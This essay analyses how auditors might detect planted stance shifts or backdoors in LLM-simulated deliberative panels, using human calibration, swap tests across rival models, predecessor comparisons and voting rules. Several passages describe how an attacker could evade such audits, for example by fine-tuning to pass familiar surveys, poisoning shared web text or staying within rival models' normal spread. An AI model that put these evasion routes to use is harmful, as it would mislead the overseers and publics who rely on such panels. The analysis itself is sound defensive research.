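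GPT-6-sol's personas were no more accurate on differences between groups. When one demographic group in the survey favoured a position more than another, the personas got the direction right in 49 of 110 comparisons and wrong in 51, with ties in the other 10. Longer personas didn't reduce the average error, which was 30 points when each persona contained only four demographic facts and 31 points when it contained a full life story.

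*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports much smaller errors. Its system got the direction of group differences right 84.3% of the time, and only about 6% of its answers would have to change for its results to match those of real opinion surveys. The system had trained on surveys from the same families as those it was compared with, which may explain much of why its errors were smaller. Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well after seeing a few examples, whereas the Korean personas had no survey answers to learn from. If so, an auditor can expect small errors on questions that resemble past surveys and much larger ones elsewhere.

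An unimpressive simulation can also easily look like a good one. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared four models with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. On American social attitudes, the models at best matched the table. On a survey of values in 63 countries, they were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the best simple predictor, and the larger models were no better. The models were given only each person's demographics, so the results don't show how well a twin with detailed records would do.

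### Why some twins look better than others

Twins with detailed records have produced both encouraging and discouraging results. Park and colleagues found that twins built from interviews alone matched 69.4% of people's General Social Survey answers, and adding survey records raised this to the 72.8% reported earlier. Giving everyone the most common answer to each question would have matched 59.3%. (Three of the study's researchers later co-founded a company that sells such simulations, though they had designed the study and collected the data before that.)

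Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested digital twins built from people's answers to more than 500 questions. They ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share a news article. The average correlation between people and their twins was about 0.20. On an accuracy measure that gives credit for near misses, the twins scored 0.748, compared with 0.734 for a model given no information about the person.

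Part of the difference comes from how the correlations were calculated. Peng and colleagues point out that Park's team calculated them across all the questions one person answered, whereas their own compare different people's answers to one question. Suppose nearly everyone wants good schools and hardly anyone wants to subsidise opera. A twin that gives the typical answer to both questions will match most people fairly well, so the correlation across questions will be high. But if all the twins give typical answers, their answers can't show which people support the subsidy more than others do.

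That probably isn't the whole explanation. Park's team now also reports a correlation of 0.64 on survey questions with ordered answers, using a statistic that normally compares people within a question. The subject matter probably explains some of the rest. Park and colleagues report that participants directly stated the answers to about one in ten of the survey questions in their interviews, and that the answers to roughly another four in ten could be inferred. Peng's outcomes came from new studies on varied subjects, including luxury goods and privacy, and the twins' records were often of little relevance to them. Even a conventional statistical model, trained on the same records and up to 650 people's real answers to the question, reached a correlation below 0.29.

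Park's team also used a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, while most of Peng's results come from GPT-4.1. But newer models didn't do better in Peng's tests, where the best set-up reached a correlation of only 0.232. Peng's correlation is probably the better guide for a planted shift on a question that nobody has thought to ask.

The Dutch results are relatively discouraging. Jia and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of answers to the panel's regular questionnaires when given no information about the person, and 53.1% when given a profile and relevant earlier answers. The simulations were least accurate for people with unusual patterns of answers, so a panel built this way would misrepresent the dissenters whose views matter most to a deliberation.

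Sounding like someone is a separate ability from sharing their views. Wellyanto et al. had one researcher's friends and colleagues chat by text with both the researcher and a model imitating the researcher. The participants told the two apart in only 13 of 20 rounds, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. But the topics were problems like rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, so the game barely tested whether the model shared the researcher's views.

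A high correlation between people and twins doesn't rule out tampering. An attacker could add the same amount to every twin's rating without changing the correlation, so the auditor also has to compare averages. But the twins' average can be wrong even without tampering. The average answer of Peng's twins differed from the real people's by 0.35 standard deviations, which makes it about as accurate as the average of ten randomly chosen people.

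### Changes of mind

The best test of a simulated deliberation is a real one on the same question, and one exists for the two South Korean nuclear reactors mentioned earlier, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. In 2017, the organisers surveyed the panel before its members received any information, after they had studied the issue, and after a final three-day session. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* built 498 agents from the records of people who had answered the first survey, then ran a version of the process on six models. The table shows support for resuming construction among those who chose a side.

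| Stage | Real panel | Simulated panels, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Before any information | 57.0% | 29% to 89% |
| After information | 59.3% | 34% to 63% |
| At the end | 59.2% | 31% to 49% |

The real panel ended with a clear majority for resuming construction, while all six simulated panels ended with a majority for halting it. Yet when asked directly, without a persona, all six models correctly reported that the real panel had recommended resuming construction. The final session hardly changed the real panel's overall view, but debate moved some simulated panels by 18 points. The sealed-monologue control ended with a similar result.

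The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the agents read short summaries, while the real panel also had expert presentations, question-and-answer sessions and moderators. Each persona contained only age, sex, province, occupation and party, and more detailed personas might have matched the panel more closely. But if an anti-nuclear attacker had altered one of these models, a majority for halting would not have revealed it, because the unaltered models also produced one.

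Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, made a similar comparison with America in One Room, a 2019 event at which 526 registered voters read balanced briefings and deliberated. The participants' hostility towards the opposing party fell by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Simulated participants running on GPT-5.1 became 0.50 points more hostile after reading the briefings. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3, hostility fell five to seven times as much as among the real participants. On DeepSeek V3, it hardly changed.

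The simulated people read the briefings but didn't discuss them, which may explain part of the gap. A control suggests that it doesn't explain all of it. When Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefings with unrelated articles on pasta, gardening and chess, hostility fell by 0.75 points on both GPT-5.1 and Gemini.

The spread of opinion also needs checking, because an attacker could polarise a simulated panel without changing its average. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compares how real people's views change after they talk to a language model with how views changed in real deliberative polls. On questions from America in One Room, conversations with models increased the standard deviation of people's views by 0.11 points, whereas the original event had reduced it by 0.13.

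Real people change some of their answers even without deliberating, as Park's two-week retest showed. The auditor should therefore interview a second group twice, without deliberation in between, to measure how much change to expect anyway. Repeat interviews also keep the auditor from blaming a person's simulated twin for failing to predict answers that the person wouldn't repeat.

### How many people, and how many questions

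Suppose, unrealistically, that the unaltered model has no baseline error. The auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of size $\delta$ and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. If a share $p$ of people support the proposal, each group needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times 2p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

people. For a 5-point shift on an evenly split question, $p=0.5$ and $\delta=0.05$, which gives about 1,570 real people and as many simulated ones.

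The auditor can reduce this number in two ways. One is to collect enough simulated answers to remove almost all chance variation on that side, and then about 785 real people are enough. The other is to compare each person with their own twin, which multiplies $n$ by $1-r$, where $r$ is the correlation between their answers. With Peng's correlation of 0.20, the auditor would still need about 1,260 pairs. With a panel the size of America in One Room, the smallest shift the auditor could reliably detect would be about 6 points at best.

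Baseline error makes the problem much worse, and recruiting more people doesn't solve it. The auditor can estimate this error with control questions, which real people have also answered and which an attacker would have little reason to target. If the model overstates support on the controls by 4 points on average, the auditor subtracts 4 points from its result on the target question. But the error varies from question to question, say with a standard deviation of 15 points. A planted shift of 5 points is a third of that, so a standard test would flag the altered question about 6% of the time, compared with 5% for an untouched question.

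GPT-6-sol's typical error (root mean square) on the eight Korean questions was about 33 points, so assuming 15 points is not pessimistic. The table shows what an auditor could detect with an unlimited number of real people and control questions.

| Standard deviation of baseline error | Smallest shift detectable on one question | Questions needed to detect a 5-point shift on all of them |
|---|---|---|
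| 5 points | 14 points | 8 |
| 10 points | 28 points | 32 |
| 15 points | 42 points | 71 |
| 30 points | 84 points | 283 |

The last column assumes that the attacker favoured the same cause on every question and that the baseline errors are independent. This audit therefore has a real chance of exposing an attacker who slants a model on dozens of questions, but it would probably miss one who needs only a single verdict.

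An auditor worried about factory farming could reduce the uncertainty by using control questions about animal experiments, on which the model's innocent errors are probably similar. If errors on the two topics had a correlation of 0.8, the uncertainty would fall from 15 points to 9. But an attacker who had planted a broad slant on animal welfare would have shifted the answers to the control questions too, and the auditor would subtract that shift as if it were baseline error. Control questions about road-building would avoid this problem but provide less information about how the model handles animals.

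*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* offers a more systematic way to use control questions. For each question, the method builds a confidence interval from the first $k$ simulated answers and checks whether it contains the real average. It then chooses the largest $k$ for which few intervals miss that average, both at that $k$ and at every smaller one. This $k$ is roughly the number of real respondents the model is worth, and it determines the width of the interval for a new question. With baseline errors of 15 points, a realistic interval around a simulated 54% would run from about 25% to 83%, which is too wide to establish a majority.

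The method's guarantee holds on average over questions similar to the controls. An attacker chooses which question to target, so that question is not typical. The method's interval might therefore miss the true answer to that question even if it contains the true answer to nearly every other one.

### Correcting the result with human answers

Instead of trying to detect a planted shift, an operator can use real people's answers to remove it. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, explain several forms of this approach, which they call statistical calibration. One of them starts with $n$ real people, whose answers are $Y_i$ and whose twins answer $f(X_i)$. The operator also simulates $N$ other people from the same population, who answer $f(\tilde X_j)$. The corrected estimate is

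$$\hat\theta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nY_i-\lambda\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nf(X_i)-\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^Nf(\tilde X_j)\right),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much weight the simulated answers get. Suppose that 48% of the real people support a proposal, along with 55% of their twins and 56% of the other simulated people. With $\lambda=1$, the estimate is $48-(55-56)=49\%$. Now suppose that an attacker adds 6 points to everyone the model simulates. The estimate becomes $48-(61-62)$, which is still 49%.

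The planted shift cancels because it affects both simulated groups equally. Even a shift that affected farmers more than vegans would roughly cancel, as long as the real panel was a large random sample of the same population. The method works even if the model is inaccurate and the operator doesn't know that anyone tampered with it. Hullman and colleagues don't discuss planted shifts, but the protection follows from the formula.

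This protection removes most of the benefit of simulating people, because the operator needs real answers to the question at issue and the simulated answers then add little. An operator who has recruited enough people to correct the model may not need the model. In one study that Hullman and colleagues describe, researchers combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted ones. The result was as precise as at most 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13%. In the ideal case, a correlation of $r$ between real and simulated answers raises the effective number of people from $n$ to $n/(1-r^2)$. Peng's correlation of 0.20 would add just 4%.

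### Passing the questions everyone knows

A developer that wanted to hide a planted shift could use ordinary fine-tuning to make its model do well on established surveys. Park and colleagues fine-tuned an open model on some participants' answers and tested it on others who had answered the same questions. Its accuracy rose from 69.0% to 75.2%, higher than that of any twin they built by prompting alone. They did this openly, to improve the simulation. But a model with the same training and a planted view on factory farming could also score well, as long as the test didn't mention animals.

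Models can do better on familiar questions even if no one designed them to. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, found that simulated respondents came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Donald Trump's approval rating but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. The three work for Verasight, a polling firm with an interest in the answer, but Peng and colleagues found something similar in academic experiments. People tend to stick with a preselected option. The digital twins in these experiments showed this tendency strongly in a classic experiment, which their underlying model's training data probably described, and not at all in a new one.

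An auditor should therefore write new control questions after the developer has released the model, put them to real people, and keep the questions and answers private until the audit is over. Each question works only once, because a developer that learns the answers can train on them. Even new questions show only how the model behaves on subjects the auditor thought to include.

### After the weekend

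Human panels can measure what people think now, two weeks later, or after a weekend of debate. A long-running survey like the Dutch one could extend this to years or decades. Neither can show what people would conclude after a long reflection, so there is still no correct answer to compare a simulated one with.

Even a simulated panel that still agreed with a human panel after the equivalent of 10,000 years of deliberation would be suspect, because people who reflected for that long might well abandon views that nearly everyone holds today. Calibrating the simulation against human panels would worsen this problem by pulling its verdict back towards present opinion.

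A human panel can still check the start of a simulated reflection. If it starts with a weekend's debate, the auditor can hold the same debate with real people, and a result as far off as the Shin-Kori one would be a good reason to stop. A close match would be much weaker evidence in the model's favour, because a backdoor could stay inactive until the debate reached a subject the human panel never discussed. A bias too small for any feasible panel to detect after one weekend could also accumulate. At a fifth of a point per simulated weekend, it would reach 20 points after a hundred. Nobody knows whether simulated opinions would drift like this, because the debates in the experiments described so far lasted only a few rounds.

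Moral progress that has already happened is a poor test of a model, because the model was trained on what later generations concluded. If it simulated people from 1750 and they came to reject slavery, that would prove very little. A fair test would need a model trained only on text from before 1750, and its success would still not show that a different, modern model was free of planted views.

Another objection to simulated deliberators would remain however accurate they became. Pew Research Center has experimented with simulated respondents but doesn't report results from them. It allows that AI may come to imitate people's answers more accurately, but maintains that asking real people for their views is part of the point of polling. The same could be said of deciding what humanity ought to value. On that view, the members of a human panel have a claim to take part in the decision, as well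 as a role in checking the simulation.

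## Comparing simulated deliberators across rival models

An operator who distrusts one model can run the same panel on another developer's model and see where the results differ. This comparison can cover the whole of a simulated reflection, whereas real people can check only its opening. Nobody appears to have used it to look for a planted stance shift, though several studies have asked competing models the same questions for other reasons.

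### The swap test

In a swap test, the auditor changes the underlying model and keeps the personas, question, briefing and debate procedure fixed. Results usually differ somewhat between two models even if nobody has tampered with either, so the auditor looks for a question on which they differ much more than usual.

Suppose a panel is considering a ban on factory farming. The auditor first runs models A and B on a set of control questions. Support is 4 points higher on A on average, and this gap varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 6 points. On the ban, support is 22 points higher on A. The gap is therefore

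$$z=\frac{22-4}{6}=3$$

standard deviations from normal. If innocent gaps follow a normal distribution, about 0.3% of them would be this unusual. That treats the 6 points as exactly known. If the auditor estimated it from only 20 control questions, the figure is about 0.9%.

The auditor also has to allow for the number of comparisons. On an agenda of 20 questions, there is about a 5% chance that at least one innocent gap will reach three standard deviations. A simple correction is to divide the acceptable risk of a false alarm, here 5%, by the number of comparisons. The table shows how big a lead A would then need, assuming every pair of models has the same average gap and spread.

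| What the auditor compares | Comparisons | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|
| Two models on one question named in advance | 1 | 15.8 points |
| Two models on 20 questions | 20 | 22.1 points |
| Every pair of six models on 20 questions | 300 | 26.6 points |

A 22-point lead easily passes if the auditor named the ban in advance, but narrowly fails if the auditor found the ban by searching the whole agenda.

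Passing the threshold justifies an inquiry. The auditor could reword the question, rerun the panel, and ask both developers what they changed in training. The auditor can't tell from the gap whether anyone intended it, which model is right, or even which model is unusual, because somebody might have pushed A towards the ban or B away from it. A third model helps identify the unusual one. If B and C are their usual distance apart and A is far from both, A is the one to investigate, though it could still be the only accurate model of the three.

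Control questions for a swap test don't need human answers, so an auditor can write hundreds of them, including questions about the far future. But the controls should be as contentious as the target. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, had scripted users with different political identities talk to six commercial systems. Every system moved towards the user's taste on whether pineapple belongs on pizza. On abortion, GPT adapted to every user, Google's Gemma refused to take a side, and Claude answered 35% of the time for strongly conservative users and hardly ever for anyone else. An auditor whose only controls were about pizza could mistake these differences in company policy for tampering.

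Comparisons between models also have to keep the language fixed. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) ranked models on a political questionnaire and found that 40% to 50% of the pairwise rankings reversed when the language changed from English to Spanish or French.

### Honest models that look altered

The worked example assumes that innocent gaps are fairly stable, but the survey of simulated Koreans in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* suggests they are not. Its published figures imply that the standard deviation of the gap ranges from 12 to 38 points across the 15 pairs of its six models, with a median of 27. At the median, an auditor would have an 80% chance of detecting a planted shift on one question only if the shift reached about 75 points. With the worked example's standard deviation of 6 points, a shift of 17 points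 would be enough.

Forced choices between two options probably exaggerate the differences between models, because a slight preference in a model can lead nearly every persona to choose the same option. Panels might differ less between models if the personas give ratings or are based on detailed interviews.

The same data show how a comparison between models could raise a convincing false alarm. On seven of the questions, the gap between GPT-6-sol and DeepSeek-V4.1 averaged less than 1 point, with a standard deviation of 17. On the eighth, about housing support for young families, 98% of GPT-6-sol's personas chose looser income limits on loans, compared with 21% of DeepSeek's. That 77-point gap is more than four standard deviations from the average on the other seven. OpenAI's GPT-6-luna was at 100%, while the four other models were between 16% and 39%. Nothing in the study suggests that anyone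 planted a housing policy in OpenAI's new models, though an auditor who saw these results might suspect OpenAI of doing so.

Models also disagree in less artificial settings. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures and then to judge how favourable each description was. The models differed by region of origin, and the American models also differed from one another on progressive values. Buyl and colleagues don't say which models are neutral, since they doubt that a neutral position exists. A swap test can't identify a neutral model either, because it uses the rivals' usual position as the baseline without showing that it is correct.

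Misses are at least as likely as false alarms. In the worked example, a planted shift of 6 points would raise A's expected lead on the ban from 4 points to 10, which is only one standard deviation from normal but could decide a close vote. An attacker who can query the rivals can measure the normal spread and stay inside it. A shift towards the rivals' position is even harder to detect. If the original model estimated support at 50% and its rivals were all near 60%, a planted increase of 8 points would bring the altered model closer to the rivals than the original was.

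### The case for independence

Dave Banerjee argues in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* that rival models can expose a secret loyalty because loyalties are uncorrelated across companies. Banerjee reasons that a loyalty exists only if a particular principal has managed to install it, and a single principal is unlikely to penetrate every leading developer at once. So if one company's model is secretly loyal to somebody, the others probably aren't loyal to the same person. If models from three companies work on the same problem and check each other, the two honest ones should flag what the disloyal one does differently.

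Banerjee contrasts this with misalignment, in which a model acquires goals its developer didn't want. Misalignment could affect every company's models together, because the technical problem is equally hard for all of them.

Banerjee acknowledges two exceptions to this argument. One actor might compromise every leading developer, though good security at each company would make this harder. Or one developer might pull so far ahead that no comparable model exists to check its own against. Banerjee thinks the second is more likely than not, and so considers comparing models across companies valuable but probably not a complete solution.

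The assumption that a backdoor serves a single principal is less likely to hold for planted stances than for planted loyalties. Few people would want a model to serve one particular executive, but many might want simulated citizens to condemn factory farming, so engineers at two companies could independently plant the same conclusion.

The argument's final step also assumes that honest models would agree. This is reasonable when they are checking a proof or looking for sabotage in code. On moral questions, the two honest checkers may disagree so much that a planted answer would not stand out.

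Whether rival companies are compromised independently depends mainly on whether an attacker can find one route into all of them. If each of three companies has an independent 10% chance of being compromised by the same attacker, all three are compromised 0.1% of the time. Adding a 2% chance that the attacker finds a shared route raises that figure to about 2.1%, roughly 20 times higher.

### Shared text and shared teachers

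*AI Integrity* (2026), an analysis of who might tamper with AI models, regards poisoned pretraining and post-training data as the main routes of attack. Developers collect much of their pretraining text from the same public web, so pages written to poison one company's pretraining data could also end up in its competitors' data. An attacker might therefore reach several developers without infiltrating any of them.

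Governments already have this kind of influence. Waight, Yang and colleagues, in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (2026), found that 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents in a large open training dataset matched media that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. The researchers then further trained a version of Llama 2 on such material. After as few as 6,400 documents, nearly 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's answers.

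Commercial models showed a matching pattern. Human annotators who compared Chinese and English answers to the same questions about China's leaders and institutions rated the Chinese answer as more favourable in 75.3% of cases. Nobody has shown that China wrote this material to influence language models, so the pattern isn't evidence of a planted shift, but it does show that one actor's text reached several companies' products. Swapping models on a Chinese-language panel might miss the effect because every model would share it, but keeping the same model and switching the panel's language could reveal it.

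The exposure is greater in languages with less text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) estimates that state media supplies up to 17.8% of all web data in Uyghur.

A government can also use the law to influence several developers at once. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. When asked in Chinese, the four models from China refused between 10% and 60% of the time, and the other five at most 2.8%. The difference was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which served the same purpose as controls in a swap test. Pan and Xu caution that their study can't prove that regulation caused the refusals. If it did, a swap test using only Chinese models would compare developers under the same pressure, so an auditor should choose rivals from different countries as well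 as different companies.

Developers may also train their models on the output of rival models. In the Phantom Transfer experiments described earlier, text written by a Google model changed which leaders and religions an OpenAI model favoured. The evidence on such transfers is mixed. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) found that faithful paraphrases could pass a preference for dolphins between copies of one model, even when the sentences disparaged dolphins. It didn't test transfer between different models.

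A supposed rival may hardly be a separate model. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. A model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers know of no publicly stated connection between the two. Before relying on a rival, an auditor could check for such overlap using questions unrelated to the panel.

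### Errors and leanings in common

Even models with no known connection make many of the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that on one leaderboard of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. The overlap was greater between more accurate models, including those from different companies, so replacing old models with better ones may make the comparison less independent.

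Taking a majority vote among models doesn't solve this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the others often outvoted it. This failure could go unnoticed in a panel debating what humanity ought to value, because that debate, unlike the legal questions, has no answer key.

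Rival models' political leanings overlap too. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) found that every model it tested leaned left, and suggests that similar training data may be the reason. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), seven of eight models scored between 19 and 39 on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Grok, the exception, averaged slightly right of zero, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 issues and found that all nine leaned the same way on eight issues. DeepSeek consistently supported the Chinese government where the others mostly opposed it.

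Part of this common lean may come from how researchers ask. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), all six models leaned left on three tests, but their answers shifted substantially when the person asking was identified as a conservative Republican. It is also unclear how much of a model's own lean carries over when it plays a persona.

These findings are compatible with Banerjee's claim about deliberately installed loyalties. Comparing rival models can still expose a planted loyalty to one company's chief executive, even if the models share a left-wing lean. The findings do limit what agreement between models can establish. If 60% of the panel supports a proposal in every model's simulation, one engineer's secret tampering is an unlikely explanation, but the models may all be wrong for the same reason.

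### Comparing a model with its predecessor

An earlier version of the same model can be a better comparison than a rival, because the two versions may share most of their innocent errors. Let $b$ be each version's baseline error. If someone planted a shift $\Delta$ in the new version only, then

$$S(M_{\text{new}})-S(M_{\text{old}})=\Delta+b_{\text{new}}-b_{\text{old}}.$$

If the two models' errors each have standard deviation $\sigma$ across questions and correlation $\rho$, the difference between them has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$. Suppose $\sigma$ is 15 points. If a rival's errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the suspect model's, the difference has a standard deviation of 15 points, and the smallest shift an auditor could reliably detect on one question is about 42 points. With an earlier version of the suspect model and a correlation of 0.95, the standard deviation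 falls to 4.7 points and the smallest detectable shift to about 13.

The correlations are invented, and models from the same company may not be highly correlated. In the Korean data, GPT-4.1-mini was much closer to Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 than to OpenAI's own GPT-6-sol. The gaps had standard deviations of 12 and 38 points, respectively. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) scored models on how evenly they handled politically opposed requests. GPT-5 scored 64.7%, GPT-5.1 52.1% and GPT-5.2 43.0%. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), which compared two generations of Gemma, says that a cleaner test would use successive checkpoints, which are copies saved at different points in one training process.

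Comparing a model with an earlier version is most useful when the developer changed little between the two releases and the tampering happened between them. If someone tampered with the pretraining that both versions share, the comparison cancels out the resulting shift along with the unintentional errors they share, so a rival model is the better comparison.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, shows how to compare models carefully. Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and measured whether they became more self-interested, less willing to accept human control or more compliant with harmful requests. Each version answered every question twice, so that Kaplan could compare it with itself and estimate how much apparent change was noise. On self-interest, 2 of 40 such comparisons wrongly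 indicated a change, about as many as expected by chance.

On self-interest and acceptance of control, the method could reliably detect changes of about 3 to 11 points, depending on the model and the measure. Those figures apply to averages over 30 questions, each asked in six wordings, not to a shift on a single verdict. When Kaplan found no change, the results included an upper bound on any change the method could have missed. The same judging model scored both versions, so any bias it applied equally to both cancelled out.

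Kaplan also found that reasoning can hide a change. When it could reason before answering, one model trained on data that was 75% harmful seemed no more self-interested than a version trained only on good advice. With reasoning switched off, it gave the desired answer 30 percentage points less often. Auditors should therefore compare versions with and without reasoning, though nobody has tested whether reasoning also hides a planted stance.

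Averages can also hide a change. Timoneda ran the same abortion script on Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July. On a scale where 10 is most favourable to legal abortion, the overall averages were 5.10 and 4.72, counting refusals as 5. But Grok 3 adapted its answers to both liberals and conservatives, while Grok 4.3 adapted only to conservatives. The equivalent in a simulated panel would be a shift among one type of persona, so the auditor should compare groups as well as overall averages, and correct for the extra comparisons.

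Timoneda can't tell whether xAI intended the change, and nobody outside xAI can repeat the test because Grok 3 is no longer available. The New York Times applied old system prompts in a comparison reported by The Decoder. That method recreates a product's old instructions but can't restore retired weights. An operator who expects to need an earlier version should save its weights if they are public, or otherwise run a broad set of questions on it and keep the answers.

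The auditor also needs to know when a model changed, because its name may stay the same. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) tracked chatbots daily and found that Mistral's answers changed mid-month, along with its chat interface. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) traced one sudden change in GPT-4o's answers to an update. Another change, on 3 September 2024, affected several Claude and GPT models together, and the researchers couldn't explain it. Changes on the same day at two companies could look like a coordinated attack, but they could also come from how the researchers collected the answers.

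### Reading both comparisons together

A simulated panel may agree with both real people and rival models' panels, with only the people, with only the rival panels, or with neither. Two groups agree when the gap between them is within its normal range.

| With people | With rivals | Most likely explanation | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | Agrees | The model is working normally on this question | A small shift, or a backdoor that hasn't activated |
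| Agrees | Differs | The rivals share an error that this model avoids | A planted shift that happens to cancel the model's own error |
| Differs | Agrees | The models share a baseline error | Poisoned data that reached all of them |
| Differs | Differs | An error peculiar to this model | A planted shift, which makes this the best case for an inquiry |

In the Korean study, 69% of Qwen's personas chose environmental protection over economic growth, close to the 68% of real people, while the rival models' figures ranged from 81% to 100%. An auditor without the human answers would have suspected Qwen, the most accurate model on this question. On support for families, only 2% to 11% of each model's personas preferred tax benefits to cash, compared with 56% of real people. All six simulated Shin-Kori panels also erred in the same direction, ending with a majority against the real panel's verdict.

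GPT-6-sol differed from both people and rival models on climate technology. Only 12% of its personas put renewable energy ahead of recycling, compared with 51% of people and 46% to 71% of personas on the other models. Again, nothing suggests tampering. If 1% of models had a planted shift on a given question, and half of those models but only 5% of the others differed from both people and rivals, a model that differed from both would have about a 9% chance of containing a planted shift. That is nine times the starting 1% and well worth investigating, but an innocent explanation would still be about ten times as likely.

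The auditor has no human answers against which to check the later stages of a long reflection, and can only compare the model with its rivals. If the models agree, they could all be right or share an error, and no present-day panel could determine which. If they disagree, at most one of their verdicts can match what people would have concluded, so the operator has a reason not to act on any of them yet.

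## How the design of a deliberation limits a planted shift

Audits and comparisons can miss a planted shift, so an operator also needs procedures that limit the damage from a shift nobody has found. The damage depends on the voting rule, which models are on the panel, and what people do with the result.

### Close votes and high thresholds

Suppose that with the original model, 48% of a simulated panel would support a ban on factory farming, and a planted shift adds 3 points. Under majority rule, the ban passes with 51%. If the rules require two-thirds, it fails with or without the shift, and the attacker would need to add almost 19 points to pass it.

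A higher threshold exposes other proposals to a planted shift. A proposal with 65% support passes under majority rule either way, but 3 extra points would carry it past a two-thirds threshold. Raising the threshold helps when fewer proposals have support close to the new one. If support for different proposals were normally distributed around 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points, an upward shift of 3 points would reverse the outcome of about 12% of votes under majority rule and 4% under a two-thirds rule.

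A two-thirds rule also helps anyone who wants a proposal to fail, since just over a third of the panel can block it. Whoever words the question therefore has some power over the result. Opponents of factory farming need two-thirds of the panel to pass "ban factory farming" but only just over a third to defeat "continue to allow factory farming."

High thresholds may also limit a planted shift less in a simulated panel than in a human one. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, more than two-thirds of GPT-6-sol's unaltered personas took the same side on seven of the eight policy questions, while real respondents did so on only two.

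### Dividing the seats among models

An operator can also divide the seats among models from different developers. If model $m$ has a share $s_m$ of the seats and its simulated people shift by $\Delta_m$ on average, the pooled vote shifts by

$$\Delta_{\text{total}}=\sum_m s_m\Delta_m.$$

Dividing the seats among several models limits how far one altered model can shift the overall result. If the altered model simulates a third of the participants and shifts their views by 12 points, the overall result shifts by 4. An operator who fills most of the seats with the cheapest model loses much of this protection if that model is the altered one.

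The operator could take a separate verdict from each model instead of pooling the votes. The table compares the rules for three models with equal numbers of seats, where only model A is altered. All the figures are invented.

| Support for the proposal | Pooled majority | Majority of models | All models must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rises from 47% to 59%, B is at 48%, C at 49% | Reversed | Unchanged | Unchanged |
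| A rises from 47% to 51%, B is at 52%, C at 44% | Unchanged | Reversed | Unchanged |
| A falls from 58% to 46%, B is at 57%, C at 56% | Unchanged | Unchanged | Reversed |

Pooling results across models is vulnerable to a large shift in one model. Counting each model's verdict as one vote removes that weakness, but a small shift can then change the outcome if the altered model has the deciding vote. Requiring every model to agree gives each developer a veto.

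Requiring both a pooled majority and a majority of models would have preserved the original result in all three cases. Australia has a similar rule for constitutional amendments, which need a national majority and majorities in at least four of the six states. But an attacker who wants a proposal to fail has to prevent only one of the two majorities.

None of these rules deals with errors that rival models share. All six models in the Shin-Kori experiment ended on the opposite side from the real panel, so even a unanimity rule would have approved the wrong verdict. Mixing models may not add much variety either. Low and colleagues found that opinions on Habermolt from agents hosted elsewhere, which presumably ran on a wider range of models, were about as similar to one another as those the platform's own agents wrote unattended.

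### Whether altered participants could persuade the others

The seat calculation assumes that the altered deliberators don't influence anyone else. Suppose the altered model has a share $s$ of the seats and a shift of $d$, and everyone else moves by a fraction $g$ of that shift. The total is then

$$\Delta_{\text{total}}=d\,[s+(1-s)g].$$

With a third of the seats, a 12-point shift and $g=0.25$, the panel moves by 6 points instead of 4.

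Some experiments suggest that $g$ could be large. In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) report that one participant trained to mislead cut a group's accuracy on factual questions from 69% to 25%, though retraining the other participants largely removed the effect. Planting a stance in a model wouldn't teach it to persuade, so the attacker would have to train it to do that as well.

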